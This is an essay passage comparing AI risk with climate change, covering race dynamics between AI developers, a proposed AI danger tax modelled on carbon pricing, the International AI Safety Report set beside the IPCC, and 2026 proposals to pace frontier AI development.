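Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible Type 2a vulnerability, the type that involves a few powerful actors. In a note, he describes a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or give up its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks, so the race could end in disaster even if nobody in it wants one.

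An invented example shows how the trap works. A careful developer could launch now with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, or test for another year and reduce the chance to 2 per cent. If it waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that a reckless rival will launch first, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk from waiting is then:

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%

Even a developer who cares only about safety would launch now, because the risk is 10 per cent if it launches and 12.8 per cent if it waits. If the rival also agreed to wait, the risk would be close to 2 per cent. The agreement would not have to be completely reliable, because waiting is safer whenever the chance of the rival launching first is below about 44 per cent.

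Everyday reliance on AI looks more like Type 2b, the type that includes "worse global warming". An insurer lets software settle small claims, a student has it write an essay, and a ministry uses it to answer letters. Each saves time or money, and no single choice noticeably weakens society. Nielsen sees the same structure in AI development itself. He writes that everyone has an individual incentive to help create more powerful systems, even if the result is an enormous collective risk.

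AI may therefore belong to both types, and each danger makes the other worse. Ordinary users' subscriptions pay for the next round of the AI race, and the race produces better systems for them to rely on. Motorists likewise pay for new oil wells. But no oil company could devastate civilization by drilling first, so fossil fuels have no counterpart to the race.

Type 2a and Type 2b dangers respond to different remedies. Bostrom thinks that making even a few powerful states more peaceable could help greatly against Type 2a. His "safe first strike" scenario, for example, would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. With Type 2b, a change in attitude among a few leaders would have little effect on millions of insurers, students and ministries. Bostrom says that caution by one actor alone may not help much against a Type 2a danger and would do "basically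 nothing" against Type 2b.

### Is slow harm less dangerous?

A slow danger leaves time to develop remedies and substitutes, which would be impossible during a catastrophe that lasted a week. Solar power became cheap while warming was still in its early stages, and manufacturers developed most substitutes for the CFCs in refrigerators after the Montreal Protocol.

People can also take longer to become alarmed when a danger develops slowly. Bess admits in *Fossil Fuels and Climate Change* that he spent most of the 1990s researching and writing a book about green ideas in France, yet assumed that the full impact of climate change was a couple of centuries away. He thought that nuclear weapons, poverty, pandemics and terrorism were more urgent. This is only one historian's recollection, but it suggests that people can know a good deal about a slow danger and still feel no urgency.

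However, alarm does not guarantee action. During the Cold War, as Bostrom points out, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could begin at any moment. Eliminating most of the weapons would have made everyone safer and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The rivals failed to reach a full agreement even though the danger was immediate, so the slowness of climate change cannot be the only reason that climate talks have disappointed.

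Extra time is valuable only if protection improves faster than the danger grows. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. With fossil fuels, it is fairly clear what to speed up, because solar panels and batteries supply the same electricity as a coal plant without the CO2.

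A substitute for AI is harder to imagine than one for fossil fuels, because the benefit and the suspected harm both come from replacing human work. A company buys the system so that it will need fewer people, and Kulveit and colleagues fear a society in which nobody needs people's work. A program that only advised staff would preserve their skills and bargaining power, but the company would still have to pay them. Researchers can develop better tests of AI systems and better ways to detect forgeries, which would reduce some of the damage but not the dependence on AI.

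The slow build-up of CO2 from fossil fuels was useful partly because scientists could measure it decades before the worst harm. Without a comparable record for AI, people may mistake a delay in harm for safety. Twenty years of gradual harm from AI would probably give less warning than twenty years of CO2 build-up did.

### A tax on AI danger

Nielsen suggests "some sort of AI danger tax", patterned on a carbon tax. Companies would pay for harms such as misinformation and bias, including harms from models they had released for anyone to use. He does not develop the idea, but he notes a difficulty with it, which is that some harms are immediate while others lie in the future.

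Economists have a standard way to tax future harm from a stock. The tax on each unit should equal all the damage that the unit will ever do, valued at today's worth. If each unit does the same damage every year for as long as it lasts, then:

tax per unit = yearly damage per unit ÷ (discount rate + removal rate)

The discount rate is the percentage by which a dollar of damage counts for less with each year of delay. The removal rate, d in the stock model, is the share of the stock that disappears each year. If a unit does 1 dollar of damage a year, the discount rate is 3 per cent and the removal rate is 1 per cent, each year's damage counts for about 4 per cent less than the last. The total is 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25 dollars, and the tax equals that total. If the removal rate is 20 per cent, the tax is 1 ÷ 0.23, or about 4.35 dollars. The textbook chapter *Regulation Over Time* uses the term "pure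 flow pollutant" for one that does not carry over to the next period. The tax on such a pollutant would be roughly one year's damage.

The discount rate matters most for persistent harms. Raising it from 1 to 5 per cent cuts the tax on the persistent substance from 50 dollars to about 17, but cuts the tax on the short-lived one only from 4.76 dollars to 4. Anyone who sets the tax on a lasting harm therefore has to decide how much weight to give people in the distant future, which is both an ethical and an economic question.

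In Golosov, Hassler and Krusell's model of the world economy and climate, the best carbon tax, as a share of GDP, depends only on discounting, the expected damage and how fast carbon leaves the air. Under their assumptions, a government can set this tax without forecasting output or CO2 levels.

A government that wanted to tax AI for every million automated decisions would know neither the yearly damage nor the removal rate. If the removal rate could be from 1 to 20 per cent and the yearly damage from 1 to 10 dollars, the right tax would lie between 4.35 and 250 dollars, a 57-fold range. The tax would also be the same for a million film recommendations as for a million parole decisions, unless someone worked out the damage for each kind.

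AI also benefits people who do not pay for it, and Nielsen says that these benefits may be large for published models. The logic of taxing hidden harms implies that a model whose free benefits exceed those harms should receive a subsidy. He adds that a project run by an anonymous group with no money would be hard to tax.

The small number of AI companies complicates the matter further. Martin Herran and Rubio find that the best production tax on a polluter with market power is lower than the pollution alone would justify, and may even be negative. Such a company already limits its output to keep prices high, so it pollutes less than competing firms would. This is a weak argument for leniency towards AI companies as long as they are racing for customers, because each then tries to sell as much as it can.

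A limit on quantity might suit a lasting danger better than a tax. Karp and Hoel (2001) report that, in several studies of accumulating pollutants, limits become more attractive when the stock decays slowly and when the damage from each further unit rises steeply. A tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity to the market, which is risky if a slight excess could push the stock past a threshold. A limit also needs a unit, and the EU's AI law already uses one that officials can check. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But this figure measures the size of a model, and a small model in the wrong place could do more harm than a large one.

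Even where the unit is clear, a tax may achieve less than it should in theory. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) analysed 21 carbon-pricing schemes and found statistically significant emissions cuts of 5 to 21 per cent in most of them, or 4 to 15 per cent after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. These cuts are nowhere near enough to reach net zero, but they show that a smaller review cited by Katzenstein, which found a negligible effect, is too pessimistic.

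A tax on immediate harms that courts or regulators can already value, such as fraud using cloned voices, seems workable. For the slow loss of skills and influence, the tax rate would be a guess. A small levy to pay for measuring those losses would be easier to defend, because setting it would not require knowing how large they are.

### The climate panel and its AI counterpart

The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report, and more than a hundred experts contribute. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the IPCC, it reviews existing research without recommending which policies governments should adopt.

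The IPCC and the AI report differ in speed and authority. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, partly because its 195 member governments approve the summary line by line. That would be too slow for AI, where a report could be out of date before it was approved. But once governments have approved each line, they cannot easily dispute the findings at the next round of treaty talks. Governments nominate advisers to the AI report, but its writers decide what goes in, so governments have not formally endorsed its conclusions. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI, which could give such findings wider political standing.

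The IPCC can also relate thousands of studies to a few shared quantities, such as tonnes of CO2 and degrees of warming. Writers on AI have to combine laboratory tests, company statements and surveys that measure different things. This is a disadvantage, but perhaps not a decisive one. Katzenstein quotes the political scientist Bentley Allan, who argues that climate scientists won political attention despite large uncertainties by presenting warming as a potentially catastrophic security problem. But that attention has not been enough to bring down fossil emissions, which are higher now than when the IPCC published its first report in 1990.

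### Pledges, pauses and the pace of AI

Climate diplomacy shows the risk of relying on a single binding treaty. As Katzenstein recounts, governments began trying to build a central system of agreed cuts in 1990, but the attempt collapsed at the Copenhagen conference of 2009. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and international bodies check its progress. Katzenstein draws on the political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor to argue that such a system works only with robust pledges, reliable review and some way to penalize those who persistently refuse to cooperate.

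These conditions are a useful test for the proposals of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press describes as a way to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

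The evaluators and auditors could do the review, if companies let them see enough and publish their findings. The pledges so far concern inspection more than speed. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so a company that leaves it loses only goodwill. Support is also incomplete. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his own company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

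In the example of the two developers, a company that slows down alone may increase the danger. Amodei's second and third steps therefore matter more than the first, and nobody can take them alone. Rival companies that agreed to slow down might also breach competition law unless governments gave them permission. Such an agreement is more feasible than a worldwide limit on coal because there are few leading developers. In late September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, Axios reported, but they are still far from agreeing on limits that each side can verify.

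Bess's timetable is also a problem, because he proposes changing the United Nations gradually over the coming century so that it can coordinate responses to all four of his dangers. That might be soon enough for sea-level rise, which will continue for several hundred years, but it would be far too late for an AI race that ended in the 2030s.

Pacing AI development would do less to limit everyday reliance on AI. If every company stopped training new models, insurers and ministries could keep installing existing ones. Similarly, a ban on new oil wells would leave existing wells in production. To slow the growth of reliance, a government would need rules about use, such as requiring public offices to keep enough trained staff to work without AI.

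To be useful, a pause also has to lead to lasting change. Katzenstein describes how China roughly halved CO2 emissions in Beijing for the 2008 Olympics by closing factories, stopping building work and restricting cars. The reduction was temporary because the measures were. A year's pause in AI training could achieve more if researchers used it to develop new tests or governments used it to agree on penalties. Otherwise, the race would resume with the same incentives.
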